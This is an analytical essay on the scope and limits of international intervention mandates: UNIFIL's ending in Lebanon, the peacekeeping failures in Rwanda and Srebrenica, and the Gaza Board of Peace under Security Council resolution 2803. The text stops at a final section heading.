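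In Cyprus, the best evidence on whether pressure would help produce a settlement comes from April 2004, when both communities voted on a UN plan to reunite the island. About 65 per cent of Turkish Cypriots supported it and 76 per cent of Greek Cypriots rejected it. The Greek Cypriots knew that Cyprus would join the European Union a week later whatever they decided, so they lacked a strong incentive to compromise. The EU could have supplied one without putting lives at risk. Removing the peacekeepers would put most of the pressure on people who live near the ceasefire line and little on Turkey, which keeps tens of thousands of troops in the north. The small but real chance that the peacekeepers prevent deaths therefore seems worth more than the doubtful chance that removing them would produce a deal.

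### Lebanon's interim force

The UN created its Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL) in March 1978, after Israel invaded southern Lebanon to fight Palestinian militants. Its original purposes, according to the United Nations' *UN peacekeeping mission in Lebanon extended for a ‘final time’*, were to confirm Israel's withdrawal, restore peace and security, and help the Lebanese government regain its authority in the area. Observers could check whether Israel had withdrawn, although the withdrawal took 22 years. Israel invaded again in 1982 and left only in 2000, when the UN drew the Blue Line to confirm that it had gone. The other two purposes had no clear end point.

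By then Hezbollah, an armed movement backed by Iran, controlled much of the south. It fought a month-long war with Israel in 2006, which ended with Security Council resolution 1701. The Council raised UNIFIL's troop limit to 15,000 and told it to monitor the ceasefire. UNIFIL also had to support the Lebanese army as it moved south and help it keep the land between the Blue Line and the Litani River free of other armed groups. The mandate had grown, but the Council did not ask UNIFIL to govern or to disarm Hezbollah on its own.

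The argument over UNIFIL's record centres on that limit. Israel calls the force a failure because Hezbollah built a huge arsenal while UNIFIL was there. Its commander, Major General Diodato Abagnara, replies, "My mandate is not to disarm Hezbollah" (Naharnet, *UNIFIL preparing to leave south Lebanon with still no plan*, 2026). The force says it helped preserve calm for 17 years, until the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 set off a regional war.

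Both accounts are partly right. Fear of another war as destructive as the one in 2006 probably did more than UNIFIL to keep the border quiet. UNIFIL could still prevent minor incidents from escalating, because its officers talked to both armies. But the argument that calm did harm is stronger for Lebanon than for Cyprus. Hezbollah used the quiet years to prepare for a larger war, and UNIFIL could neither prevent this nor persuade the Council to act. Trying to disarm Hezbollah by force might have ended as badly as UNOSOM II's campaign against Aidid.

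### August 2025: the United States insists on a date

The United States broke the routine in 2025. Naharnet's *UN Security Council to vote on ending peacekeeping mission in Lebanon* reports that the United States wanted UNIFIL to end within a year. It also signalled that it would veto a renewal without a clear closing date. Because UNIFIL's mandate would have expired without a renewal, the United States did not face the reverse veto that keeps the UN mission in Kosovo open.

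France, which drafts the Council's resolutions on Lebanon, had first proposed another year and only an "intention" to work towards withdrawal (The New Arab's *UN Security Council to decide fate of UNIFIL mandate in Lebanon*). The other members apparently did not want to end the force and preferred to look at conditions on the ground (Security Council Report's *UN Peace Operations at a Crossroads*, 2026). The Council compromised on a final extension of 16 months, longer than usual, and adopted it unanimously on 28 August. The acting American ambassador, Dorothy Shea, said it was the last extension her country would support (TRT World).

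Under resolution 2790, UNIFIL must end operations on 31 December 2026 and withdraw within a year. During the withdrawal it may protect UN staff and property, rescue aid workers in danger and, within its capacities, help protect civilians and deliver aid. The Council wanted the Lebanese government to become the "sole provider of security" in the south, but it did not make UNIFIL's departure depend on this.

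Each side in the negotiations had a good argument. Hezbollah was unlikely to give up all its weapons soon, so making UNIFIL's departure depend on conditions could have kept it there for decades more. A fixed end date avoided that problem, but it meant the Council was predicting in August 2025 that the Lebanese army would be ready 16 months later. The prediction looked reasonable for a while. In January 2026 the army announced that it had finished clearing Hezbollah's weapons from the area south of the Litani.

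### A deadline in the middle of a war

On 2 March 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Hezbollah fired at Israel. Israel responded with air strikes and a ground invasion. By late June the fighting had killed 4,230 people in Lebanon, according to Lebanese government figures in Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), and attacks during the war had killed seven peacekeepers. Israel occupied land up to ten kilometres north of the Blue Line. The National (2026) observed that this destroyed French hopes that the Lebanese army would gradually take over the south as UNIFIL left.

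The Secretary-General had to send the Council options for what should follow UNIFIL by 1 June. He proposed three sizes of UN force, all smaller than the existing one:

| Uniformed personnel | Unarmed observers | What the force could do |
|---|---|---|
| About 5,525 | 350 | Observe the Blue Line and the area up to the Litani, position itself between the parties and investigate violations further north |
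| About 3,370 | 285 | Investigate violations south of the Litani, with only partial monitoring |
| About 1,980 | 215 | Limited monitoring and liaison, with no ability to stand between the parties |

The Council did not choose one. On 26 June Israel, Lebanon and the United States signed a framework agreement under which Israeli forces would withdraw in stages as the Lebanese army took control, on condition that Hezbollah and other armed groups had verifiably disarmed. The parties left the details to a later security annex. Security Council Report points out that the agreement gave no role to UNIFIL, a UN successor or the Council. Hezbollah rejected it, and by November the talks had stalled, with Israel refusing to leave until Hezbollah disarmed and Hezbollah refusing to accept that order. Eastern Slavonia also had a sequence of disarmament and handover, but both parties had accepted it and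 5,000 UN troops were present to carry it out.

The United States still opposed any extension of UNIFIL but was willing to accept another international presence, perhaps a civilian force or a private contractor. Lebanon and Hezbollah both rejected a contractor. Hezbollah's supporters had sometimes attacked UNIFIL, but the group now said it would accept UNIFIL or another UN-mandated force. France and Italy had offered in June to lead a coalition to support Lebanon but had not settled its mandate. Council members repeated their support for UNIFIL in November, but Kossaify (2026), in *6 weeks before UNIFIL exits Lebanon, Security Council backs mission*, found no mention of a replacement.

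Lebanon's prime minister, Nawaf Salam, told Sewell and Mroue that France was preparing a resolution to let UNIFIL keep clearing mines, escorting aid convoys and monitoring violations after its mandate ended, and that American officials were "open to considering" this (*Lebanon's prime minister says a proposal is underway to have UN peacekeepers stay on* (2026)). Most of the 7,500 peacekeepers had expected to leave within about six months. The French draft would give the troops six months longer, and France planned to show it to the other permanent members of the Security Council first to avoid a veto (Asharq Al-Awsat's *French Plan for Post-UNIFIL Lebanon Calls for Phased Withdrawal of Int'l Forces* (2026)).

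On 2 December, *تفاصيل مسودة الورقة الفرنسية حول مستقبل اليونيفيل* (El Hajj Moussa, 2026) described a French draft that kept 31 December as the end of UNIFIL's mandate but allowed until the end of 2027 to wind up the mission. A day later, *France Aims to Merge US-Israel-Lebanon Deal With UNSC Resolution 1701* (Ditz, 2026) reported that France was still finalising the text and wanted to reconcile resolution 1701 with the June agreement.

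If the Council adopts something like this, UNIFIL will formally close but continue to do part of its old job for another year. The American deadline has still made governments negotiate over what should replace the force, which 47 years of ordinary expiry dates did not. They have not agreed on a replacement, and the deadline does not give the Lebanese army access to land that Israel occupies. About 11,000 people still live there, mostly in Christian villages, and depend on UNIFIL's convoys to reach the rest of the country. Unless the Council changes resolution 2790, from 1 January the departing troops may still help these residents where they can, but will no longer have the job of monitoring the Blue Line.

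## Rwanda and Srebrenica: when a narrow mandate cost lives

UNIFIL's commander could reasonably reply that disarming Hezbollah was not his job. Peacekeepers in Rwanda in 1994 and in the Bosnian town of Srebrenica in 1995 had similarly limited mandates, and they were there when the genocides began. These are the strongest cases against a minimal mandate. The UN published inquiries into both in 1999, when Kofi Annan was Secretary-General. He had run its peacekeeping department during the Rwandan genocide and for much of the Bosnian war.

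### The cable of 11 January

In August 1993 Rwanda's Hutu-dominated government signed a peace agreement with the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mainly Tutsi rebel movement. The two sides wanted an international force that would guarantee security throughout the country, track down hidden weapons and deal with armed gangs. They got much less, according to an independent inquiry for the United Nations led by the former Swedish prime minister Ingvar Carlsson. A team under the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire estimated that the job needed 4,500 troops. The United States had suggested 100, and UN officials, who doubted that the Security Council would agree to 4,500, asked for 2,548.

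The Council created the force, UNAMIR, on 5 October 1993, the day after the battle in Mogadishu ended. The Council left out a proposal that the troops help recover illegal weapons. The troops were to contribute to the security of Kigali, the capital, within a weapons-secure area "established by the parties".

On 11 January 1994 Dallaire, now the force's commander, cabled New York about an informant who trained the Interahamwe, the militia of the president's party. The informant said he had orders to register all the Tutsi in Kigali, which he suspected was for their extermination, and that his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes. He said the militia also planned to kill some Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw its contingent, the force's best equipped. He offered to reveal a cache of at least 135 weapons, and Dallaire intended to act within 36 hours.

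Annan's department replied that the raid would go beyond the mandate. It told Dallaire to take the information to President Juvénal Habyarimana instead, and to avoid "a course of action that might lead to the use of force". Dallaire and the UN's envoy told Habyarimana, who promised to investigate but never reported back. His party's president reportedly ordered faster distribution of weapons to the militia. When Dallaire asked again in February to search for weapons, Annan pointed out that the parties, not the UN, were supposed to establish the secure area.

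Headquarters had some reason for caution. Dallaire himself thought the informant might be setting a trap, and the Council had deliberately weakened this part of the mandate. The Carlsson inquiry therefore did not criticise the department for reading the mandate as forbidding the raid. It criticised officials for never telling the Council that the mandate was dangerously weak. The Council had almost three months to change the mandate, but the officials did not ask it to.

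### From 2,500 troops to 270

On the evening of 6 April somebody shot down Habyarimana's plane. Within an hour the Presidential Guard was setting up roadblocks, and by the next day soldiers had murdered the prime minister and ten Belgian peacekeepers sent to guard her. The informant had said the militia hoped Belgium would withdraw its troops. Belgium now decided to do so, and lobbied for the whole UN force to leave.

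About 2,000 people had taken refuge at a school in Kigali where Belgian peacekeepers were based. On 11 April, after French troops had evacuated the foreigners, the Belgians left too, trying to conceal their departure from the refugees. Soldiers and militiamen waiting outside then massacred many of those who remained.

The Council voted unanimously on 21 April to cut the force to about 270. Nigeria had argued for strengthening it, and Britain cited Somalia as a reason not to. In some 100 days, the killers murdered about 800,000 people, mostly Tutsi but also Hutu who opposed the extremists. The genocide ended when the RPF won the war in July.

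The mandate seems to have been more flexible than the replies to Dallaire had implied. On 9 April headquarters told him to make every effort not to exceed it. Headquarters gave him discretion to do so if this was essential to evacuate foreign nationals, but nobody gave him the same discretion to save Rwandans.

### The promise of a safe area

By April 1993, Bosnian Serb forces were close to capturing Srebrenica, a Bosniak enclave in eastern Bosnia. The Security Council demanded that everyone treat the town as a "safe area" free from armed attack. According to the United Nations' *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999), UN officials then told the commander of the peacekeepers in Bosnia that the demand created no military obligation to establish or protect such an area. Meanwhile, the commander had persuaded the town's defenders to hand over weapons in exchange for a ceasefire and a small UN presence.

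In June the Council extended the policy, which now covered six places, in resolution 836. The resolution gave the peacekeepers the job of deterring attacks, but its drafters avoided the words "protect" and "defend" and tied the use of force to "acting in self-defence". Some governments that voted for the resolution still described it as a promise to stop attacks by force.

The UN's commander estimated that deterring attacks would take about 34,000 more troops. The Council approved a "light option" of 7,600, which relied on the threat of NATO air strikes. None of the resolution's sponsors was then willing to contribute any of the extra troops. By July 1995 the Dutch battalion in Srebrenica was short about 150 of its 600 soldiers because Serb forces would not let them return from leave. The besiegers had 1,000 to 2,000 well-equipped men, with tanks and artillery.

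The Serb attack began on 6 July. The defenders asked for their weapons back, but the UN refused, saying it was responsible for defending the enclave. The Dutch commander repeatedly asked for air support, but his superiors discouraged or delayed his requests, partly because Serb forces had taken hundreds of peacekeepers hostage after air strikes in May. The town fell on 11 July. Over the following days, Serb forces killed at least 8,372 people, according to Global Issues' *UN establishes International Day of reflection for Srebrenica genocide* (2024).

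### Authority, means and will

The peacekeepers may have failed because they had too little authority to act, because they had too few troops and supplies to act effectively, or because their superiors and governments did not want them to act.

Lack of authority best explains why Dallaire did not raid the arms cache in Kigali in January 1994. A clear power to seize weapons would have let him carry out the raid. The cache was too small to decide the outcome of the genocide, but the Carlsson inquiry thought that leaving it alone showed the extremists that the UN would not be assertive.

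A lack of authority explains less of the failure after the killing began. In November 1993 Dallaire had sent New York draft rules of engagement that allowed force to stop crimes against humanity. Headquarters never formally answered, and the inquiry thought he could reasonably treat the rules as approved. But his troops did not apply the rule on crimes against humanity when the genocide started, and some abandoned politicians they had orders to guard. At Srebrenica, the UN itself concluded that even the narrowest reading of the mandate clearly justified air support once Serb tanks were firing at Dutch positions.

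Both forces were poorly equipped. In Rwanda, UNAMIR had five roadworthy armoured vehicles, and two days into the genocide most of its units had only enough drinking water for one or two days. The Carlsson inquiry still concluded that 2,500 troops should have been able to stop or at least limit the massacres. UNAMIR could not, because its contingents were badly supplied and some no longer obeyed its commander. At Srebrenica, the Dutch infantry could not have held off a determined attack without air support.

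Political will explains the most, since governments controlled both the authority and the means. The best evidence comes from Bosnia in August 1995, when NATO began a sustained bombing campaign after a Serb attack on a market in Sarajevo. NATO acted under the same resolution that had been in force when Srebrenica fell, but governments were now more willing to use it. The bombing, together with Croatian and Bosnian government offensives, helped end the war within months.

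A broader mandate alone would therefore not have been enough in either place. But the mandates' limits made inaction easier to defend, because officials who decided not to help could say they were following the rules.

The missions may also have left some people worse off than no mission would have. Rwandans gathered at UN posts because they expected protection, and gathering there made them easier to find when the troops left. Srebrenica's defenders had given up weapons, although the UN doubts that returning the weapons would have changed the battle. If an intervener will not defend people, it should at least tell them so before they come to rely on it.

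### Could 5,000 troops have stopped the genocide?

Dallaire later said that with 5,000 troops and the right mandate he could have saved thousands of lives. *A Rwandan Retrospective* recounts that senior officers from several countries with peacekeeping experience examined this claim at a conference and supported its basic premise. In *Preventing Genocide*, Feil (1998) concluded that a modern force of 5,000, arriving between 7 and 21 April, could have stopped much of the violence in Kigali and prevented it from spreading to the countryside.

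Alan Kuperman, who also criticised the intervention in Libya, thinks this is a myth. In *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention*, he argues that the killers murdered at least 500,000 Tutsi, about three-quarters of those in Rwanda, too quickly for outside troops to save most of them. He assumes that President Clinton could not have known of a nationwide genocide until about 20 April. A large American force would then have taken weeks to fly in, and he estimates that it could have saved no more than a quarter of the victims.

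A reply hosted by Global Policy Forum argues that Clinton knew earlier than Kuperman claims, and that Kuperman exaggerates how far the killing had spread in its first two weeks when he calculates that half the victims were dead by 21 April. Human Rights Watch adds that the major governments understood the gravity of the crisis within 24 hours and could have used troops who were already close by. The evacuation of foreigners strongly supports this point, since French soldiers began landing in Kigali for it on 8 April, and Belgian and Italian troops followed.

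Feil and Kuperman could both be roughly right, because they are partly answering different questions. Feil asks what 5,000 troops could have done if they had arrived in the first two weeks, while Kuperman asks how soon a force from the United States could have arrived. Even on Kuperman's estimate, intervention could have saved a quarter of the 500,000 victims, or 125,000 people, so his estimate is a poor argument for staying out. And if the killing was as fast as he thinks, it was even more important for troops already in Rwanda to have the power to act.

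### Protecting civilians becomes a standard task

The Council gave peacekeepers in Sierra Leone an explicit mandate to protect civilians in October 1999, shortly before the two inquiries reported. Di Salvatore and colleagues note that this was the only such mandate by the end of the 1990s, and that almost all UN operations since have had one. In 2000 a UN panel on peace operations, chaired by the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi, recommended reversing the presumption that had constrained Dallaire. It said peacekeepers who witness violence against civilians should be presumed to have authority to stop it, within their means.

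Peacekeepers have not always acted on this authority. In 2014 the UN's internal auditors reviewed 507 attacks or threats of attack on civilians in places where peacekeepers had protection mandates. The missions had responded immediately to only about 20 per cent, and almost never used force.

Larger missions seem to save lives. Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon (2013) compared monthly counts of UN personnel and of civilians deliberately killed in African civil wars from 1991 to 2008. Allowing for other differences between the conflicts, their model predicted about 106 civilian deaths a month with no UN troops and fewer than two with 8,000. Deaths were also lower when missions had more police, but not when they had more unarmed observers.

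As with Fortna's findings on renewed wars, the choice of where to send peacekeepers may distort these figures. If governments avoid the most dangerous wars, peacekeepers will look more effective than they are.

More troops may also help less when the government is doing the killing. Di Salvatore and colleagues re-examined the 2013 study using data on each mission's orders and found that governments and rebels responded differently to civilian protection mandates. Hanne Fjelde, Hultman and Desirée Nilsson (2019) found that peacekeepers stationed in an area reduced killings by rebels but not by government forces. Missions usually need the government's consent to stay, so confronting its army could end their work. In Rwanda in 1994, the killers included the army and the Presidential Guard, which makes it a hard case for any mission that depends on consent.

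Broad mandates can also achieve things that soldiers alone cannot. Robert Blair, Jessica Di Salvatore and Hannah Smidt (2023) studied UN missions in Africa since the end of the Cold War. They compared each country with itself over time and used a second statistical method to reduce selection bias. Countries scored clearly higher on democracy when missions had a mandate to promote it. The relationship was stronger for civilian staff than for soldiers and police, and stronger when missions worked with governments than when they bypassed them. The study therefore supports giving missions more tasks but offers little support for letting them impose laws as the High Representative did in Bosnia.

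### Emergency powers and the speed of 1994

A limit without exceptions still applies when crossing it would be right. If Dallaire could exceed his orders whenever he was sure that lives depended on it, so could a commander whose informant was lying. Headquarters could not know in January which kind of commander it was dealing with, so any rule strict enough to stop the deceived one would also have stopped Dallaire.

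A common reply is that the intervener does not need discretion, because it can keep a narrow mandate and ask its principal for emergency powers when it needs them. The record of 1994 is a severe test of this:

| Event | Days after the plane crash |
|---|---|
| The Council cuts the force to about 270 | 15 |
| The Secretary-General asks it to reconsider and consider force | 23 |
| The Council authorises 5,500 troops | 41 |
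| The Council authorises a French-led force | 77 |
| The RPF controls nearly all of Rwanda | 103 |
| The enlarged UN force still has only 550 troops | 110 |

The Council took 18 days to answer the Secretary-General's request. At the genocide's average rate of about 8,000 deaths a day, roughly 144,000 people died in that time. In The Foreign Service Journal (2019), an American official recalls immediately telling the State Department that the peacekeepers could restore order only with a new mission and the equipment for it. The new mission and equipment arrived after the genocide had ended.

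The Council could act quickly when a powerful member wanted it to. It authorised the French-led force two days after France's formal offer, and France had troops ready. Emergency powers can therefore work if the principal is willing and someone has already prepared the means. They would have had a much better chance in January, when there were 85 days left, than in April. For the Council to act in January, officials would have needed a duty to tell it whenever the mandate prevented them from responding to a grave threat.

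None of this helps if the principal understands the danger and still refuses. On 21 April the Council voted to shrink the force, though it knew that thousands of civilians were dead. A possible compromise is to give the intervener standing authority to stop killings already under way, but make that authority lapse within days unless the principal confirms it. This would have let Dallaire's troops defend the people at the school without waiting for New York. It would not have covered the arms cache in January, because the mass killing had not started, and the Council might well have let the authority lapse in April.

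## Gaza since 2025: a temporary mandate and a wider charter

The Security Council gave the force it controlled in Rwanda too little authority, whereas in Gaza it gave a great deal of authority to a body it did not control. On 17 November 2025 the Council authorised the new Board of Peace, led by President Donald Trump, to run the territory's transition until the end of 2027. Two months later the Board's founders signed a charter that describes work in conflict areas generally and does not mention Gaza, though the Board was still not governing anyone at the start of December 2026.

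### What resolution 2803 authorises

The war began in October 2023, when Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that ruled Gaza, led attacks that killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Israel's response has killed 74,000 Palestinians, according to *Trump's Board of Peace faults Israel and Hamas* (Cornwell, 2026). A ceasefire took effect in October 2025 under a 20-point plan from Trump. The UN Security Council endorsed the plan in *Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2025) and attached it as an annex.

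The resolution welcomed the Board as "a transitional administration with international legal personality", so it can sign agreements and own property in its own name. The Board was to plan and fund Gaza's redevelopment, coordinate aid and supervise a committee of Palestinian technocrats who would run daily services. It could also create bodies for "any such additional tasks as may be necessary" to carry out Trump's plan, which gives it broad scope to expand its role.

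The Council also authorised an International Stabilization Force, under a command acceptable to the Board, to use "all necessary measures". The force's tasks include demilitarising Gaza, protecting civilians, training police and helping to secure the borders. The resolution does not cite Chapter VII, but commentators have generally read it as an enforcement resolution because it authorises "all necessary measures" and finds that the situation in Gaza threatens regional peace.

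The mandate has an end state and an end date. The end state is reached when the Palestinian Authority, which administers parts of the West Bank, "has satisfactorily completed its reform program" and can "securely and effectively take back control of Gaza". The resolution does not specify who decides when this has happened. It defines the reforms only by reference to "various proposals", including a peace plan Trump published in 2020 and a later Saudi-French one. Guyana's representative objected to "preconditions that are not measurable", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza, Adopting Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2025). Israel's withdrawal depends on separate milestones that Israel must agree to, and its troops may hold a perimeter until Gaza is "properly secure".

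The end date is much clearer. The authority of both the Board and the force lapses on 31 December 2027 unless the Council extends it. The United States can veto any attempt to end it sooner, and Russia or China could veto a renewal. Both abstained in 2025, so the expiry clause gave them a second chance to decide. While the mandate lasts, the Council's only routine check is a written progress report, which it "requests" from the Board every six months.

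### The charter beside the resolution

The founders signed the charter in Davos, Switzerland, on 22 January 2026. The White House did not include the text in its announcement, but Magid (2026), in *Full text*, published the version that had gone out with the invitations. It differs from the resolution on almost every point that limits the Board:

| Subject | Resolution 2803 | Charter |
|---|---|---|
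| Place | Gaza | "Areas affected or threatened by conflict" |
| Job | Oversee Gaza's government, rebuilding and demilitarisation | Promote stability, restore lawful governance and secure peace |
| Chairman | Trump, under the annexed plan | Trump by name, with no fixed term |
| Members | No criteria | States the chairman invites |
| Interpretation | No provision | The chairman has the final say |
| Reports | To the Security Council every six months | From the Executive Board to member states every quarter |
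| End state | A reformed Palestinian Authority takes over | None |
| Expiry | 31 December 2027, unless the Council renews | The end of each odd-numbered year, unless the chairman renews |

The charter appoints Trump personally as chairman and separately makes him the representative of the United States, so he could remain chairman after his presidency ends in January 2029. He can lose the post against his will only if the Executive Board, whose members he selects and can remove, unanimously finds him incapacitated. He also chooses his successor. The member states vote on budgets and policy, but their decisions need his approval. He can veto the Executive Board's decisions at any time and issue directives without a vote.

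Member states serve on the Board for up to three years, though this limit does not apply to a state that pays more than $1 billion in cash in the first year. The chairman decides whether to renew a state's term, and he can expel a member unless two-thirds of the member states object. According to Just Security's *Establishing the Board of Peace* (2026), Trump withdrew Canada's invitation because of a speech by its prime minister. The members' main protection is that they can leave immediately, and the Board cannot make them join a mission or pay for one.

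The chairman is also the "final authority" on what the charter means. Like Bosnia's High Representative, he can interpret the text that gives him his powers. According to Just Security, this extends to disputes about how far those powers go. The clause covers only disputes inside the Board and gives him no authority over the meaning of resolution 2803.

The rules for amending the charter protect the chairman's position better than the limits on the Board's mission. The chapters on membership, governance and dissolution can change only if every member state and the chairman agree. That requirement doesn't cover the chapter on the Board's mission, so the chairman and two-thirds of the members could rewrite it, though the mission is already so broad that they may never need to.

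The Board's expiry clause is less strict than it looks, because the intervener's own leader controls renewal. The organisation dissolves automatically unless its chairman, acting alone, renews it. His first deadline is 21 November 2027, 40 days before the Council's authorisation runs out. Because the Council decides separately whether to renew the mandate, the Board could outlast its authority in Gaza, or dissolve and leave nobody to use a renewed mandate.

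### Can the Council supervise a body it did not create?

The Council can redirect or abolish any subsidiary organ it sets up. The UN administrations in Kosovo and East Timor answered to the Council in this way, but the Board does not. Southey (2025), in *The Security Council as Architect?*, points out that the resolution provides no mechanism for the UN to oversee the Board. She thinks this strains the doctrine that the Council may not delegate its powers to an outside body without proper oversight. *UN Security Council Resolution 2803 and the Comprehensive Plan*, from the Israeli think tank JCFA, also finds the framework ambiguous about authority and accountability.

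The journalist Ayesha Naz goes further in JURIST's *A Veto You Can’t See*, arguing that the Board answers "to its chairman, and to no one else". Naz wants the General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice whether the Council may empower such a body. Naz also argues that the Council's elected members should refuse to support another one without annual financial disclosure, a transparent way of choosing its leaders and a clause that restores full Council oversight after a set period. Resolution 2803 already partly meets the last condition, because the Board's authority expires.

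The Council has also often authorised outsiders it did not command, including the American-led force in Somalia and NATO in Libya. In its 2007 ruling on Kosovo, the European Court of Human Rights treated the NATO-led force's acts as the UN's own because the Council had kept "ultimate authority and control". The court did not think the reverse veto alone disproved that control. By that reasoning, the Council's delegation to the Board might well be lawful.

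But most of those outsiders were soldiers with a military task, and the Board is supposed to oversee a government. Bosnia's High Representative is a closer precedent, but he is chosen by a group of governments, and Trump decides which governments join the Board.

The Council can review its authorisation of the Board but has little control over the Board itself. It can ask for reports, change the resolution or let it expire, though the United States can veto any change. It cannot dismiss the chairman, audit the accounts or annul a decision. The Council therefore has a great deal of power over the Board's role in Gaza at the end of 2027, when the authorisation is due to expire, but very little before then.

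Southey also has an objection that better supervision would not answer. In 2024 the International Court of Justice advised that Israel's presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful, and that the Palestinians' right to self-determination could not depend on negotiations with the occupier. Resolution 2803 nevertheless makes even a "pathway" to statehood wait for reform and redevelopment. Nobody asked the people of Gaza to vote on the Board, whereas the East Timorese had voted for independence before the UN took over. Sierra Leone's representative told the Council that it could not "extinguish, suspend or condition" the Palestinians' right, but he voted for the resolution. Russia explained its decision not to veto partly by citing the Palestinian Authority's position, so the plan had some Palestinian support.

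### A wider mandate or a second organisation?

The charter does not mention Gaza, which led some observers to conclude that the Board was outgrowing its mandate before it had started work. EUISS, the European Union's security research institute, warned that the Board might be positioning itself as an alternative to the UN. In Davos, Trump had shown interest in the dispute between Egypt and Ethiopia over Ethiopia's dam on the Nile. Egypt had joined the Board but Ethiopia had not, which would make it hard for the Board to mediate neutrally.

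Just Security interprets the charter differently, as a treaty that creates a new international organisation, which can rely on resolution 2803 in Gaza. Elsewhere, the Board has no special authority. It cannot order states to do anything, and it would need another country's consent or a new Council decision to send a force there.

This interpretation seems legally right, because a group of states cannot enlarge a Security Council mandate by signing a treaty among themselves. The scope of the Gaza mandate has not changed since November 2025. But the Council did not bar the Board from working outside Gaza, and there is a risk that its two roles will affect each other. The Board can use the prestige of the Council's endorsement in other conflicts, and a chairman with worldwide ambitions may make decisions in Gaza that serve those ambitions.

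The Board's legal form then became less certain. Naz reports that Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, told senators in June 2026 that the administration would turn the Board into an international nongovernmental organisation. Rubio added that Congress could oversee only the $10 billion the United States had pledged, which would leave out another $7 billion from Gulf states. Naz thinks the Council's authorisation would survive the change, but this is debatable because the Council welcomed a body with "international legal personality", which nongovernmental organisations generally lack.

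### The case for a nimble body

The Board's supporters argue that existing institutions have been tried and have not worked. The charter's preamble refers to institutions that "have too often failed" and approaches that "foster perpetual dependency", and calls for a "more nimble and effective" body. The record of Bosnia's High Representative since 1995 and the Security Council's response to Rwanda in 1994 lend this argument some support. EUISS dislikes the Board's design but concedes that vetoes have repeatedly stopped the Security Council from acting, as they did after Russia invaded Ukraine.

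The Council also had a ceasefire to save. The American representative acknowledged complaints that the text was unclear, but told the Council that "a vote against this resolution is a vote to return to war". Panama's representative said the perfect was the enemy of the good. Russia had circulated a draft that would have put the force under the UN's usual peacekeeping arrangements, but the United States could have vetoed it, and Israel might not have cooperated with such a force.

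The best reason for putting Trump in charge is probably that Israel listens to an American president more than to any UN official. That is a reason for him to lead the work in Gaza while he is president, but not for letting him stay on after he leaves office or for having the same organisation work in other conflicts.

### Waiting for Israel

The Board could decide quickly, but it could not make Israel or Hamas carry out its decisions. In May 2026 Nickolay Mladenov, a former UN envoy who runs the Board's work in Gaza, admitted in its first report to the Security Council that the truce had stalled over disarming Hamas. By July only 28 of the 62 invited countries had joined the Board, according to Naz. The Board's officials had envisioned a force of 20,000, but Israel had approved 200 troops for a trial near the southern city of Rafah, with no timetable.

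That month, Hamas accepted a 15-point roadmap for giving up its weapons and handing over government. Mladenov discussed the deal with Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, on 3 August (AsiaOne, *Board of Peace envoy meets with Netanyahu on Gaza disarmament deal*, 2026). The Board was demanding that Israel comply with the peace plan while Israeli ministers tried to abandon it (Nerozzi, *Board of Peace demands Netanyahu cease Gaza attacks killing civilians*, 2026). Netanyahu rejected the plan on 9 August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Board of Peace* (2026). Israel refused to withdraw until Hamas no longer existed as an armed group, so nobody found out whether Hamas would keep its promise.

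In its second report, in November, the Board blamed both sides. It criticised Israel for continuing its strikes, restricting supplies and failing to decide how a new Palestinian police force would train and deploy. It found that Hamas was still attacking Israeli troops and taxing goods that entered Gaza. The Board warned that a ceasefire "that delivers nothing visible cannot be sustained indefinitely", and asked the Security Council to press both parties to stop delaying (Lee and Amiri, 2026, *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza, warning of ceasefire collapse*). The reporting duty gave the Board a regular occasion to tell its principal that the mandate was failing, even though it had looked like a weak form of supervision. UN officials never gave the Council such a warning about Rwanda before the genocide.

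Then the Board reportedly threatened to quit. On 21 November i24NEWS's *Board of Peace threatens to return Gaza oversight to UN* (2026) quoted an anonymous source close to the Board as saying the Board would "return the keys to the UN" unless Israel got rid of Hamas by agreement or by force. Eight days later Asharq Al-Awsat's *Mladenov Presses Netanyahu to Honor Gaza Commitments* (2026) cited an Israeli official and two other sources who said Mladenov had sent Netanyahu a similar warning. The i24NEWS source argued that this would hurt Israel, because Hamas would remain in power and the UN would become responsible for Gaza again. Resolution 2803 has no procedure for returning the mandate, and the UN had no administration waiting to take over. The threat still made sense as a bargaining move, since the Board had few other ways to pressure Israel.

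On 29 November Israel approved an "initial pilot" of the force, and its foreign minister said the next day that the troops would come from Morocco and Uganda. Israel did not give a start date. AsiaOne's *Board of Peace officials brief Trump and UN on Gaza developments* (2026) attributes Israel's approval to months of American pressure, though the reported threat may also have helped. Mladenov welcomed the agreement when he briefed the Council, but also called on Israel to turn its aid approvals into deliveries (Kossaify, 2026, *Collapse of Gaza ceasefire would leave no peace plan to return to*).

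Israel's foreign ministry described the troops as having "one mission: disarming Hamas", according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The Security Council had also told the force to protect civilians, train police and secure aid routes. Israel could narrow the force's job by controlling who enters Gaza, without any change to the resolution. This makes a 2025 warning by Russia's representative more relevant. He or she said that peace-enforcement tasks could turn the force into "a party to the conflict", and disarming Hamas is the task most likely to do so if Hamas resists.

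### Powers without control

At the start of December 2026, Hamas still controlled the third of Gaza where nearly all of its more than two million people live. Israel occupied the rest, most of it in ruins. The Board held no territory, and Israel was blocking or delaying most of the powers the Council had given it:

| Power under resolution 2803 | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
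| Oversee a Palestinian committee that runs Gaza | Israel had not let the committee in |
| Deploy a force that may use "all necessary measures" | Israel had cleared a first group but set no start date |
| Train and support a new police force | Israel had not approved the arrangements |
| Rebuild Gaza | Israel said this could not begin until Hamas disarmed |

Meanwhile an estimated 1.36 million people were living in tents and makeshift shelters, and local health authorities had counted 1,679 Palestinians killed since the ceasefire began.

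The Board has had very little control over Gaza in practice, although the resolution and the charter appear to make it one of the most powerful interveners of the past century. Because it has been so weak, the broad wording of its mandate has not mattered much so far. But if Israel and Hamas stopped obstructing the plan, the Board could start using all of its powers without another Security Council vote.

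## What separated the bounded interventions from those that grew

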